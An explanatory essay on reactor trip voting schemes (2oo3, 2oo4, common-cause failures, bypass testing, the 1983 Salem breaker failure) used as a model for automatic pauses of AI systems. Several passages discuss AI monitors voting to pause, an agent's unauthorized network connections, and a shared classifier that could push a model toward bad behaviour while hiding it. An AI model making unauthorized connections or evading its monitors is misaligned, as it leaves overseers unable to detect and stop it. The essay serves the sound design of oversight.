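# Two-out-of-four voting in reactor shutdown systems as a model for triggering AI pauses

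## How a vote among channels trades missed trips against false ones

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a limit. In this shutdown, called a *trip* or scram, neutron-absorbing control rods are rapidly inserted into the core to stop the chain reaction. Plants rarely trip a reactor on a single instrument's reading. They measure the same quantity with several instruments and trip when a set number of the readings cross the limit, usually two out of three or two out of four (written 2oo3 and 2oo4).

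Similar logic could govern an automatic AI pause, meaning a halt or throttling of a training run, an evaluation, a model service or the underlying computers. Like reactor alarms, alarms about an AI system can miss a real problem or go off without one, so pausing only when several alarms agree is an obvious rule to consider. Whether it is a good rule depends on how voting affects both kinds of error and on whether the alarms fail independently, which reactor engineers have learned not to take for granted.

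### Two errors and one channel

A *channel* is one complete path from a sensor or other source to a yes-or-no signal of whether some quantity is past its limit. A shutdown system with one channel can fail in two ways. In a *missed trip*, it fails to shut down the plant in a real emergency. In a *false trip*, which engineers call a spurious trip, it shuts down a healthy plant.

False trips can do harm, even though they leave the plant in a safe state and IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, classes them as "safe failures". The reliability engineers Lundteigen and Rausand describe several of these harms in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A false trip stops production and strains equipment through the extra shutdown and start-up, and start-up brings hazards of its own. People lose confidence in a system that keeps tripping without cause. Sometimes the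 false action is itself the accident, as when an airbag inflates in front of someone who is driving normally.

With one channel and a sensor of given quality, the designer can reduce missed trips only by accepting more false ones, and vice versa. The designer makes this tradeoff by moving the *set point*, the measured value at which the channel signals. A cautious set point catches emergencies early but also trips on harmless swings. Relaxing it prevents those false trips, but the channel then misses some emergencies. A better sensor can reduce both errors.

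A second channel can reduce missed trips or false ones, depending on how the votes are combined. *Probability calculations*, a worksheet for instrument technicians, describes a furnace with two high-temperature switches, each of which controls a fuel valve. In one layout either switch can cut the fuel (1oo2), and in the other both must act (2oo2). The 1oo2 furnace is more likely to shut off when it overheats, which the trade calls dependability, while the 2oo2 furnace is more likely to keep running when nothing is wrong, which is called security.

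One exercise describes a furnace with two sets of a switch and a valve, both of which must work to shut it off. If each set has a 40% chance of failing to act, the furnace will fail to shut off 64% of the time. A fictional technician gets 80% by adding the two chances, which counts the cases where both sets fail (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) twice. Most of the minus signs in the formulas below correct for this kind of double counting.

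A system has *redundancy* when several channels do the same job. It also has *diversity* if those channels differ in physical principle, design, maker or software, so that one fault is unlikely to disable them all. Diversity matters more but costs more than redundancy, which is easy to add by ordering more of the same part.

Designers also have to decide how the system should treat a dead channel. *Fail-safe* design counts a loss of power or signal as a vote to trip, so that a cut cable isn't mistaken for normal conditions. The design criteria of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) require a protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state that its designers can show to be acceptable, if it is disconnected, loses energy or is exposed to a harsh environment. This turns some would-be missed trips into false ones, a problem that the formulas in *Spurious activation analysis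 of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) address.

### Counting the ways to be wrong

Suppose for now that the channels are equally good and fail independently. Let p be the chance that a channel stays silent when a real emergency comes. Let q be the chance that it signals falsely in some fixed period, say a week, and count false signals in the same week as simultaneous. (How long two signals really have to overlap is a design choice of its own.)

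A 2oo3 system misses an emergency when at least two of its three channels are silent. Exactly two channels can be silent in three ways, with a total probability of 3p²(1−p), and all three are silent with probability p³, so the chance of a miss is 3p² − 2p³. The same calculation with q in place of p gives the chance of a false trip, 3q² − 2q³.

With four channels and the same two-vote threshold, missed trips and false trips no longer have the same formula. Any two working channels are enough to trip the reactor, so a missed trip now requires at least three silent ones. The probability that exactly three are silent is 4p³(1−p), and the probability that all four are silent is p⁴, for a total of 4p³ − 3p⁴. A false trip still requires only two false signals, and four channels contain six pairs. Adding the probabilities of exactly two, three and four false signals gives 6q²(1−q)² + 4q³(1−q) + q⁴,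 which simplifies to 6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴.

With p and q both at 1%, the usual rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a missed trip | p = 0.01 | Chance of a false trip | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | p | 0.01 | q | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | p² | 0.0001 | 2q − q² | 0.0199 |
| 2oo2 | 2p − p² | 0.0199 | q² | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.000298 | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.000298 |
| 2oo4 | 4p³ − 3p⁴ | 0.00000397 | 6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴ | 0.000592 |

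Each two-channel rule makes one error a hundred times less likely and the other about twice as likely. A vote needs at least three channels to make both errors less likely than they are with a single channel, and here three channels make each error about 34 times less likely.

Adding a fourth channel makes missed trips about 75 times rarer and doubles the false ones, a trade most owners would accept. A three-channel system can't trip once two channels have failed undetected, while a four-channel system still can. False trips double because six pairs of channels, instead of three, can raise a false alarm together. If the period is a week, a plant with 2oo3 voting trips falsely about once in 65 years and a plant with 2oo4 about once in 32, compared with once in two years for a single channel.

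The two error columns should be weighted differently, though, because a missed trip can happen only in a real emergency, which may never come, while a false trip can happen in any quiet week. The total number of each error therefore depends on how often emergencies happen as well as on the voting rule, and a shutdown system for very rare emergencies will produce mostly false trips even when q is small.

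According to Lundteigen and Rausand, a system that needs k votes out of n to trip behaves, with respect to false trips, like a system with a threshold of n − k + 1. The k-out-of-n system can tolerate n − k silent channels and k − 1 false signals. For a 2oo3 system the two thresholds are the same, so its two entries in the table are identical. Raising the threshold of a 2oo4 system to three votes swaps the two figures in the last row. The hardware stays the same, and the threshold reflects which error the owner is more concerned about, which is the missed trip for reactor designers who choose two votes out of four.

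The chances of missed and false trips depend on how the votes are combined as well as how many there are. Muta, in *The Basic Idea of Quantitative Model of Reactor Protection System*, names two typical reactor arrangements, 2oo4 and "1-out-of-2 twice". The second splits four channels into two pairs and trips when at least one channel in each pair signals. With the same 1% figures, its missed-trip chance is about 0.0002, fifty times that of 2oo4, because two silent channels in the same pair are enough to block the trip. Its false-trip chance is a little lower than that of 2oo4, about 0.0004, because two of the six possible pairs of false signals no longer cause a trip.

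### What happens when a channel leaves the vote

Channels need testing and repair while the reactor runs. Technicians can put a channel in *bypass*, which takes it out of the vote, or leave it tripped, which counts as a constant vote for shutdown. With one channel in bypass, a 2oo4 system becomes 2oo3. With one channel tripped, it needs only one more signal from the other three, so it becomes 1oo3. A 2oo3 system has one less channel to spare, so bypass leaves 2oo2 and a tripped channel leaves 1oo2.

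Protection during testing is perhaps a better argument for the fourth channel than the 75-fold gain in the table. Bypassing one channel of a 2oo3 system raises the chance of a missed trip from 0.0003 to 0.0199, which is worse than having a single channel with no vote. Tripping the channel instead raises the chance of a false trip by the same amount. During every test, the owner of a three-channel system must therefore choose whether to be exposed to a single silent failure or a single false signal. With four channels, the owner can take one out, fall back to 2oo3 and still survive either one.

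Even with four channels, a plant must choose whether to bypass or trip a channel during testing. Tripping it leaves a 1oo3 vote, which at the same 1% figures misses only one emergency in a million but has a false-trip chance of nearly 3%, about fifty times that of the full 2oo4 vote. Practice seems to have moved towards bypass. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a leaflet from a supplier of test equipment, some plants test with the channel tripped, but many now use bypass, which the NRC has allowed for limited periods because the added risk to the plant is very small.

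If more than one channel is out of service, a fixed two-vote threshold becomes dangerous. With two channels left, both must vote for a trip, which is a poor rule, and with only one left the system can never trip. A patented scheme, *Power supply with nuclear reactor*, deals with this by requiring fewer votes as sensors leave service. With three or four sensors active, two votes trip the reactor; with two active, one is enough; with only one left, the reactor trips automatically. An operator therefore cannot disarm the system by bypassing its sensors one after another.

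Digital protection systems can adjust their own voting logic. *Relko Experience with Reliability Analyses of Safety Digital I&C* (instrumentation and control; Macsadiova, Sopira and Hlavac, 2014) describes systems in which each signal carries a marker of its own health, and the voting logic changes when a marker shows a fault. This makes reliability analysis harder, because analysts can no longer treat two-out-of-four voting as one fixed gate and have to work through separate combinations of detected and undetected failures. The vote also depends on correct diagnosis. If the software wrongly marks a sound channel as faulty, the system loses a correct vote.

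### Failures that channels share

Every figure so far assumes that channels fail independently. The maintenance schedule causes one mild departure from that assumption. Macsadiova and colleagues distinguish active failures, in which a module's output changes although its input did not, from passive ones, in which the input changes but the output does not. An active failure can cause a false trip and is usually noticed at once. A passive failure can go undetected until the next periodic test, so the timing of the tests matters. If these undetected failures arise at a rate λ and technicians test every channel at intervals of τ, a channel is out of action for an average share p = λτ/2 of its time.

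Channels that technicians test on the same day, however, all become more likely to have an undetected failure as the next test approaches. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, average the failure probability over the whole interval between tests and get (λτ)² for 2oo3 when the channels share no causes of failure. With p at 1%, that gives 0.0004 instead of the table's 0.0003. The same averaging doubles the 2oo4 figure from 0.000004 to 0.000008. Staggering the tests, one of the precautions that Macsadiova and colleagues list, removes the effect.

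The serious problem is the *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables or falsely triggers several channels together. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the channels to that cause. In their example, two pressure sensors read the same vessel through a single tapping point. If solids plug the tap, both sensors lose the pressure at once, even if both are working. A technician who miscalibrates both sensors also makes them fail together. The coupling factors they list include shared design, hardware, software, installation crew, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Identical instruments in one building share nearly all of these.

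The engineer K. N. Fleming proposed the standard way to put a number on this in 1975. His *beta-factor model* splits a channel's failures into two parts: a fraction β that strikes all channels together, and a remainder 1 − β that strikes each channel separately. For 2oo4 the missed-trip chance then becomes, to a close approximation,

4[(1−β)p]³ − 3[(1−β)p]⁴ + βp.

If p is again 0.01 and 5% of channel failures are shared, the independent part of the missed-trip chance is about 0.0000034 and the shared part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The total is about 0.0005, more than a hundred times the 0.000004 in the table, and over 99% of it comes from the shared term. The voting rule does not affect that term. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that it is the same for 1oo2 as for 2oo3, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

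Adding a fifth identical channel, while still requiring two votes, would lower the total from 0.000503 to 0.000500, whereas cutting β from 5% to 1% would lower it to about 0.0001. The shared part exceeds the independent part once β passes roughly 0.04%, or one channel failure in 2,500, and hardly anyone claims to separate identical channels that well. IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist for estimating β, which gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the voting logic and between 1% and 10% for sensors and the equipment that carries out the shutdown. The 5% in the worked example is an ordinary value for sensors.

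These estimates of β are uncertain. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the checklist's questions are ambiguous even to designers, that its scores look arbitrary, and that fixing one or two weaknesses does not change β. Humphreys's older checklist, from 1987, rests wholly on expert judgement, and its values for β range from 0.1% to 30%. The calculated chance that a redundant system misses a trip is nearly proportional to β, so it is just as uncertain.

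The model is also crude because real shared causes often disable some channels and spare others, which affects the value of a fourth channel. A Norwegian refinement, the PDS method, multiplies the shared term by a correction that depends on the voting rule (2.0 for 2oo3 and 1.1 for 2oo4). With β still at 5%, though it has a slightly different meaning there, the missed-trip chance is about 0.0013 for three channels and 0.00055 for four. The fourth channel therefore still more than halves the missed trips, a worthwhile reduction but far smaller than a factor of 75. A fifth would cut the shared term by about another quarter, more than the simple model predicts. The corrections rest on expert judgement too. The NRC's plant risk models use another scheme, the alpha-factor model, according to the Idaho National Laboratory (INL).

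Shared causes also produce false trips. If 5% of false signals are shared, the 2oo4 false-trip chance rises from 0.0006 to about 0.001 in the simple model. This rise is much milder than the one for missed trips because the independent part was already larger. Lundteigen and Rausand warn against assuming that the same β applies to both errors, because a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing on command but will not make it close unprompted. Shared failures can even reduce false trips. The safety consultancy exida points out that in a 1oo2 system they make missed trips worse but slightly reduce false trips, since two false signals that arrive together stop the plant once instead of twice.

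A single fault can also look like broad agreement. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine with three controllers in a 2oo3 arrangement. One controller degraded over about ten minutes, and then the turbine tripped. The logs showed fire, gas-leak and emergency-button signals all at once, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence to someone reading only the alarms, but the process data showed no emergency.

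Operating data support the arithmetic, though the evidence depends partly on a model. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, screened roughly 15,000 event records from American Westinghouse-type reactors for 1984 to 1995 and fed the relevant ones into a model of the protection system. They estimated 2.2 failures to trip per 100,000 demands, with a 90% range from about 0.6 to 5.7, and attributed some 95% of that to common causes. Nearly half came from one pair of identical circuit cards downstream of the channel vote, where extra sensors cannot help. However, the 95% is a model estimate, and the team found few significant common-cause events in those twelve years. When they included an operator pressing the manual scram button, the estimated failure rate fell by about three quarters, more than another copy of the existing equipment could have achieved, mainly because the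 manual signal does not pass through those cards.

Software has made the problem harder. In older analog systems, according to an analysis for the NRC, engineers could usually assume that shared failures came from slow processes such as corrosion or premature wear, which left time to find the first bad channel before the others failed. A programming error may leave no such time, because four computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment, and their outputs will still agree.

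Macsadiova and colleagues describe the usual defence against common-cause failure: divide the processing into two groups with different software, keep the processors out of step with each other, and use different measured quantities to detect the same accident. They still allow for a common-cause failure within a group once in 100,000 demands. The whole reactor trip function must fail less than once in 100,000 demands, so a single group would already use up the allowance, and the safety case depends heavily on the second group being truly different. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes.

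None of this arithmetic depends on the channels being pressure gauges, so it would also apply to an AI pause. But a reactor designer knows what the gauges are and roughly how often each one fails. Someone designing a pause would first have to decide which signals should vote, and work out how much their agreement would show if several of them drew on the same logs, the same model or the same few people.

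## The reactor trip system, from four sensors to falling control rods

In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps circulate water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. The hot water heats a separate supply in the steam generators, and steam from that supply drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer holds the first circuit at a steady pressure, about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi) in a typical Westinghouse reactor. If a valve sticks open and the pressure falls, water can boil against the fuel in a way that damages it. Low pressurizer pressure is therefore one of the conditions that trip the reactor, and a plain two-out-of-four (2oo4) vote decides that trip.

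### From a pressure reading to falling rods

Four transmitters measure the pressure, one for each channel. Eide and colleagues describe the equipment that follows, using the high-pressure trip as their example; the low-pressure trip uses the same vote. Each transmitter feeds a processing module, which converts the signal and passes it to a *bistable*, a switch that flips when the signal crosses the set point. The bistable thus reduces a continuous measurement to a yes or a no.

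Each bistable operates relays in two separate sets of logic, called train A and train B, and each train counts all four votes on its own. When two of the four low-pressure relays in a train have flipped, a logic card signals a driver card, which opens that train's trip breaker, a heavy switch in the power supply to the control rods.

That supply runs from motor-generator sets through both trip breakers in series to the drives, whose electromagnets hold up 40 to 60 clusters of rods. When either breaker opens, the current stops and the rods fall into the core under their own weight. Either train can therefore trip the reactor by opening its own breaker, so the two trains act as a 1oo2 system behind the 2oo4 vote. A trip is missed at this stage only if both trains fail, but a false signal from one train is enough to shut down the plant.

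Each breaker has two devices that can open it. An undervoltage coil holds the breaker closed while current flows through the coil, so a loss of power opens the breaker. A shunt coil needs power to open the breaker. A trip signal cuts the current to the undervoltage coil and energizes the shunt coil. Plants connected the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil after 1983, when both breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey stayed closed despite a valid trip signal.

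Technicians test the trains one at a time. They can leave a channel tripped while they test it, but tripping a train would shut down the reactor. So they bypass the train and close a spare breaker that carries current around the breaker being tested. The other train can still cut the power, but the plant depends on it alone during the test, which Eide and colleagues put at about two hours every other month.

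Some safety functions need power to act. At Salem, one such function sprays water inside the containment building after an accident, and its channels need power to signal for the spray. According to *RPS/SSPS*, unsigned study notes for Salem's operators that cite the plant's safety report, staff bypass a failed channel in this system instead of leaving it tripped, to reduce the chance of spraying unnecessarily. For most other functions, the plant's rules require a failed channel to be tripped.

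### Where the set point comes from

The study notes give Salem's low-pressure set point as 1,865 psi, about 370 psi below normal. The trip helps keep the fuel rods from overheating. Fuel rods normally shed heat well, because small bubbles form on their surface and carry it away. If the heat flow gets too high, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, which insulates the rod, and the rod overheats. Engineers divide the heat flow at which this would happen by the actual heat flow, and the trip is meant to keep that ratio from falling below 1.30. No gauge in the plant reads the ratio directly, but experiments on heated rods have shown how it depends on power, temperature, pressure and coolant flow, so engineers can turn a limit on the ratio into limits on quantities that instruments measure.

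The set point then has to be on the safe side of the limit, which means above it for low pressure and below it for high pressure. *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two boiling-water reactors that the South Texas Project planned but never built, lists what the margin has to cover: the instrument's error, its drift between calibrations and its response time. In simplified form, for a pressure that must not fall too low,

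S = L + E + D + rt.

Here S is the set point, L is the lowest acceptable pressure, E is the largest error, D is the drift, r is the fastest rate at which the pressure can fall in the accidents that the plant must survive, and t is the delay before the trip takes effect. Suppose L is 1,800 psi, E is 25, D is 10, the pressure can fall by 15 psi a second and the delay is two seconds. The set point is then 1,865, the same as Salem's, although these component figures are invented. If the pressure could fall twice as fast, the set point would have to rise to 1,895, at the cost of more false trips. (Real calculations usually combine the random errors statistically instead of adding them.)

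Plants regularly check the numbers that go into this sum. In the Westinghouse plants that Eide and colleagues studied, operators compared channel readings every 12 hours to catch gross drift. Every quarter, technicians fed an artificial signal into each channel and raised it until the bistable flipped. Every 18 months, or at refueling, they calibrated the transmitters and timed the channels' response and the rods' fall.

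Some set points move with the state of the plant. The *overtemperature* trip compares the temperature rise across the core, which indicates the reactor's power, with a limit that the system continuously recalculates. In the simplified form that the study notes give, the limit is

K₁ − K₂T + K₃P − f,

where T is the average coolant temperature, P is the pressure, the Ks are constants and f is a penalty for power that is unevenly spread between the top and bottom of the core. The allowed temperature rise shrinks as the coolant gets hotter or the pressure falls. This follows the boiling ratio more closely than a fixed limit on pressure can, since low pressure is more dangerous at high power.

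An interlock blocks the low-pressure trip below about 10% power, because the fuel then gives off too little heat for this kind of boiling to be a concern. Blocking the trip requires more agreement than causing it. At least three of the four power channels and both channels that measure steam pressure at the turbine must read low, so one faulty reading can't disarm the trip.

Designers still choose set points partly to avoid false trips. The standard design that South Texas adapted included a trip on high radiation near the steam lines, though South Texas dropped it. The trip's set point was far enough above background to avoid false trips and low enough to detect a large release from the fuel promptly.

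An AI company could count an agent's unauthorized network connections as precisely as a gauge measures pressure. It would still lack L and r, because nobody has done the equivalent of the heated-rod experiments to find out how many such connections are dangerous or how quickly harm follows. Without those two numbers, the company would choose the set point mostly by how many false alarms it was willing to tolerate.

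### Different quantities do not have to agree

Low pressure is one of 16 trip conditions that Eide and colleagues list for a representative Westinghouse plant. The others include high neutron flux (the chain reaction is running too fast), low coolant flow, low water level in a steam generator, and loss of voltage at the coolant pumps. Nearly every condition has its own vote, and any one condition can trip the reactor. Two channels reading low pressure will trip it, as will two reading high flux, but one of each will not. The vote screens out a single faulty channel, but the system does not need a second kind of measurement to confirm the first.

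This arrangement causes some false trips. Ten of the 16 conditions use 2oo4 voting. If each channel has a 1% chance per week of signaling falsely, as assumed earlier, a single 2oo4 vote trips the plant falsely about once in 32 years, and ten independent votes do so about once in three years. Plants can tolerate this arrangement because their channels signal falsely much less often than this example assumes.

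The reactor has several chances to trip in the same emergency. In any upset that requires a trip, at least three measured quantities can trigger one in a Westinghouse reactor, according to Eide and colleagues. NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1997), which agency staff use to judge designs, calls for at least two means of responding to each analyzed event. These must rely on different measured quantities, so that one can still reveal the problem if the other is measured wrongly. Newer designs may go further and duplicate the trip system itself. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), for a small boiling-water reactor, lists a "Diverse Protection System" alongside the primary one.

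A relief valve stuck open on Salem's pressurizer shows how the trips back each other up. As the pressure falls, the overtemperature trip acts at roughly 1,950 psi, before the low-pressure trip at 1,865. If the pressure reaches 1,765, the plant starts injecting emergency cooling water and sends another trip signal. These protections are not fully diverse, because pressure is one of the inputs to the overtemperature limit. A fault that made every pressure reading too high would raise that limit and also keep the low-pressure trip from acting. The related overpower trip has no pressure input, but it guards against excessive power and might not respond to this accident.

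One of the 16 conditions does require abnormal readings of different quantities. The plant can trip on low water in a steam generator when one of two level sensors reads low and one of two comparisons for the same steam generator shows more steam leaving than water entering. Designers can reasonably require both signs because they know a steam generator losing its water supply will show both.

A rule that paused an AI system only when two of four *different* alarms agreed would extend this exception to everything. Suppose the alarms watch network traffic, the model's reasoning, the use of computing power and reports from staff. An emergency visible only in the network traffic produces one vote, so the system misses it every time, even if every alarm works perfectly. The 2oo4 figure for missed trips assumes that all four channels ought to respond to the same emergency. To copy the reactor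 more closely, a company would need a group of independent monitors for each signal, voting among themselves, with any group able to cause a pause.

### Single failures and shared sensors

The basic legal test of a reactor's protection system is the *single-failure criterion*, under which no single failure may prevent a trip when the plant needs one. US rules also require that taking a channel out of service not reduce redundancy below the required minimum. A working 2oo3 system meets the single-failure criterion because any two channels can still trip the reactor after the third has failed. With one channel in bypass, it becomes 2oo2 and no longer meets the criterion, because both remaining channels must work.

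Counting failures this way makes sense only if a failure in one channel doesn't spread to the others, so the rules also require the channels to be physically and electrically independent. The South Texas design measures reactor pressure at four separate places, each through its own instrument line. Its four sets of logic are in separate steel cabinets, to keep a fire in one from disabling the others, and each has its own battery-backed power supply. The separation is imperfect because the plant has only three emergency diesel generators, so the fourth division's backup supply comes from the first division's diesel.

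Making the protection system independent of the ordinary control system is harder, because both often need the same measurement. The plant uses pressurizer pressure to run the heaters and sprays that keep the pressure steady, and installing separate sensors for this would be wasteful. But when a shared sensor fails, it can cause an emergency and also lose its vote to trip the reactor. If the channel that controls the pressure fails high, the control system responds to a pressure rise that isn't there and lowers the real pressure. The reactor now needs a low-pressure trip, but the failed channel still reads high and will not vote for one.

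The rules treat the first channel failure as the start of the accident and require the system to withstand another failure after it. With three channels, that leaves one good channel, which can't trip a 2oo3 system alone. A four-channel system still has two good channels, so the reactor trips. A plant with only three can use a separate sensor for control, or show that a trip based on another quantity will shut down the reactor in time. At Salem, according to the study notes, the overtemperature trip would act first in this case anyway.

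Shared sensors are a likely problem for AI monitoring too. If a company uses one classifier both to steer a model during training and to raise the alarm about it, a fault in the classifier can push the model towards bad behavior and hide the result. An extra channel helps against this fault only if it does not use the same classifier.

The single-failure criterion applies regardless of how likely a failure is. It also gives little protection against common-cause failures, so the NRC added separate requirements for diversity, particularly for digital systems.

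### One out of two, taken twice

General Electric's older boiling-water reactors arrange their four channels differently. Water boils in the core, and the rods enter from below, so high-pressure water has to push them up against gravity. The channels form two pairs, A and B, and either channel in a pair can trip that side. The valves that hold back each rod's insertion have two electrical coils, one powered from each side, and open only when both coils lose power. Shutdown therefore requires a signal from at least one channel in each pair, which is the "1-out-of-2 twice" rule mentioned earlier.

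The two error chances follow from treating each pair as a 1oo2 system. A pair fails to signal only if both its channels are silent, with probability p², and the reactor fails to trip if either pair fails:

1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

For a false trip, both pairs must signal falsely, and each does so with probability 2q − q²:

(2q − q²)².

With p and q at 1%, these come to the 0.0002 and 0.0004 given earlier. If technicians bypass a channel, its side has only one channel left, and the chance of a missed trip rises to about 0.01, compared with 0.0003 for a 2oo4 system with one channel bypassed.

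Although Salem is a Westinghouse plant, it uses the same pairing to monitor the electrical supply to its coolant pumps. The reactor trips if the frequency drops on bus H or E and also on bus F or G. If it drops only on H and E, the reactor does not trip, even though two signals are true.

When only one side has signaled, the reactor is in a *half-trip*, or half-scram. It keeps running, but either channel on the other side can now shut it down. At the same 1% figure, false signals alone would put the plant in a half-trip in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. Technicians can also trip one side deliberately to check that its equipment responds while the reactor keeps running. But during a half-trip, a single fault on the other side can shut the reactor down. At Dresden 3 in Illinois in 2010, a blown fuse produced a half-trip on side B while operators were moving part of the protection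 system to another power supply. The transfer had presumably already tripped the other side, and the reactor shut down.

General Electric's later-generation design for South Texas replaces the pairs with 2oo4 voting. Each of four sensor channels sends its vote to four sets of logic, and the reactor scrams if at least two sets trip. Operators can bypass one set, which leaves a 2oo3 vote, and an interlock then prevents them from bypassing another.

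### How often the system fails to trip

For years, engineers relied on redundancy alone. According to Eide and colleagues, the US government's advisory committee on reactor safety worried about common-cause failures, and in 1969 it questioned the accepted view that an upset combined with a failed trip would happen less than once in a million years of operation. A 1973 report estimated that the trip would fail 69 times per million demands, and a 1978 report estimated between 10 and 100 times per million.

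There have been too few real trips to confirm a failure rate as low as 22 per million demands. Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips between 1984 and 1995, and the protection system worked every time. A standard statistical convention for a record with no failures adds half a failure, which gives 0.5/1,846, or about 270 failures per million demands. Eide and colleagues consider this far too pessimistic. Including the regular tests of the trains raises the number of demands to 5,107 and lowers the estimate to about 98 per million. An estimate of 22 per million would require roughly 23,000 demands without a failure.

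The team calculated the figure of 22 by collecting data on failures of individual parts and combining them in a *fault tree*, a diagram of which combinations of failures would stop the rods from falling. They counted the system as failed if ten or more of about 50 rod clusters did not go fully in. Earlier analysts had used thresholds from two to 25 clusters. The results below are in failures per million demands. The parts in the middle column don't quite add up to the total because of rounding.

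| Part of the system | Automatic trip only | With the operator's manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Logic trains | 13 | 0.13 |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rods and drives | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 22 | 5.5 |

The channels, where the 2oo4 vote applies, account for less than a quarter of the failures in the automatic system. This share may be too high, since the model included only two of the three or more quantities that could trip the reactor in a given upset. The estimate for the largest item, simultaneous failure of the two driver cards, is weakly supported. The records contained only one such failure, in 1989, when maintenance disabled both cards during a shutdown and staff found the problem before restarting. Eide and colleagues left it out of the main calculation, so the estimate depends heavily on how often other parts had failed together.

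Eide and colleagues also studied General Electric's reactors over the same twelve years. One of those reactors, Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama, had already had a serious failure in the last step in 1980, and no change to the voting rule would have helped. 76 of its 185 rods did not go fully in because water had collected in the space meant to receive the water the moving rods displaced.

A later volume of *Reliability Study* (Wierman, Beck and colleagues, 2002) covered a third American maker, Combustion Engineering. For 1984 to 1998, it estimated 6.5 to 7.5 failures per million demands, depending on the design, and 1.6 to 5.7 when a manual trip was included. Common causes accounted for about 99% of the automatic system's failures, compared with 95% at Westinghouse plants. Across all the makers, 80% of the common-cause events came from ordinary wear or from parts that were out of specification.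 Most of these events degraded the equipment without disabling it, so routine checks had a chance to find them in time.

### How often reactors trip without need

Those 1,845 Westinghouse trips happened over 543.7 reactor-years, or about 3.4 per reactor each year. The rate has since fallen. *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues, 2012), a study for Idaho National Laboratory, counted 383 trips at all US reactors from January 2007 to July 2012. With about 104 reactors then in service, that is roughly 0.7 per reactor each year. The two counts cover different sets of plants, but that doesn't explain a drop this large. A reactor loses about two days of operation with each trip.

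In most unplanned trips, the protection system responds correctly to something that has gone wrong in the plant, often in equipment with no safety role, so these are not false trips in the sense used here. Quinn and colleagues judged that a better system or procedure might have prevented 96 of the 383 trips. The feedwater controls, which regulate the water going to the steam generators or the reactor, caused 26 of those 96, mostly through failed electronics.

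The protection system itself caused 16 trips, which is 17% of those selected and 4% of all 383. The true share could be higher, because the team did not look for the cause of every trip. The rate is about one every 36 reactor-years. Fifteen of the 16 happened during testing or maintenance, and the other was due to a design problem. So the event in the calculation, where healthy channels happen to signal falsely in the same week, hardly ever occurs in a real plant.

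In a typical case, technicians had deliberately tripped one channel for a test, and a fault or mistake affected another. At Braidwood 2 in Illinois, in 2009, one channel of the overtemperature trip was tripped for a pressure test when a brief spike appeared on another. The tripped channel already counted as one vote, so the system needed only one more from the remaining three. Investigators found no faulty part or human error that could explain the spike. They named the protection system's design as the root cause, because it put a channel in the tripped state for testing.

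Eight of the 16 combined a failed component with a test of this kind. In five, the plant had already been in a half-trip that nobody knew about. Quinn and colleagues suggest software that stops people from working on two channels at once, and an automatic indicator for half-trips, so that staff can repair the fault before they test another channel. Bypassing a channel during its test, instead of tripping it, also avoids the problem. Westinghouse got approval for this in 1986, but plants that could do it only by disconnecting wires or adding temporary ones had to keep tripping the channel.

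### What the operator adds

An automatic trip needs no human approval, and an operator can also trip the reactor at any time with a switch in the control room. At Salem, either of two switches is enough. In the South Texas design, the manual switches work independently of the sensors, the voting logic and the automatic trip actuators.

As the table above shows, the manual trip nearly eliminates failures in the logic trains, whose driver cards it bypasses, but only halves those in the channels. Eide and colleagues assumed, based on judgement, that an operator would fail to act in 1% of cases when the trip signals were visible in the control room, but in 50% when most of those signals had failed, since the operator would then have little to go on. The manual trip cannot free jammed rods, and it does not help when the breakers fail to open, because it has to open the same breakers. If the breakers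 stay closed, Salem's operators can also cut the power to the motor-generator sets.

Requiring approval would have the opposite effect. Suppose an automatic trip needed an operator's confirmation, and the operator failed to give it in 1% of real emergencies. The chance of a missed trip would rise from 22 in a million to about one in a hundred, or some 450 times higher. The same calculation applies to an AI pause that needs a person's approval, except that nobody has measured how often the approver would fail. Approval would prevent some false pauses, but that benefit would have to be large to justify such a loss of reliability.

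Operators often act before the automatic system does. They tripped the reactor by hand in 40 of the 96 cases that Quinn and colleagues examined. In December 2009, operators at Arkansas Nuclear One had shut off an overheating feedwater pump and were reducing power when the water level in a steam generator fell to about 27% of its range. They tripped the reactor before the level reached an automatic set point. In October 2010, a supervisor at Wolf Creek in Kansas saw that the crew could not reduce power fast enough and ordered a manual trip, but the automatic system shut the reactor down one second before the crew did.

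## Salem, 1983, where the vote worked and the breakers stayed closed

On the evening of February 22, 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant was at 20% power, on its way back up after refueling. Operators were moving part of its electrical supply from one set of transformers to another, a routine job, when a 4,160-volt supply line lost power. The plant lost a coolant pump, its normal lighting and the controls of the feedwater pump that was running. A minute later, the water level in one of the four steam generators fell below its set point, and the protection system sent a trip signal to both breakers, but neither opened.

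An operator tripped the reactor by hand 3.6 seconds after the signal, according to the NRC's account to Senator Joseph Biden (NRC, 1983). The supervisor had apparently ordered the manual trip because the crew was losing control of the feedwater. The control room was full of other alarms, and nobody there noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

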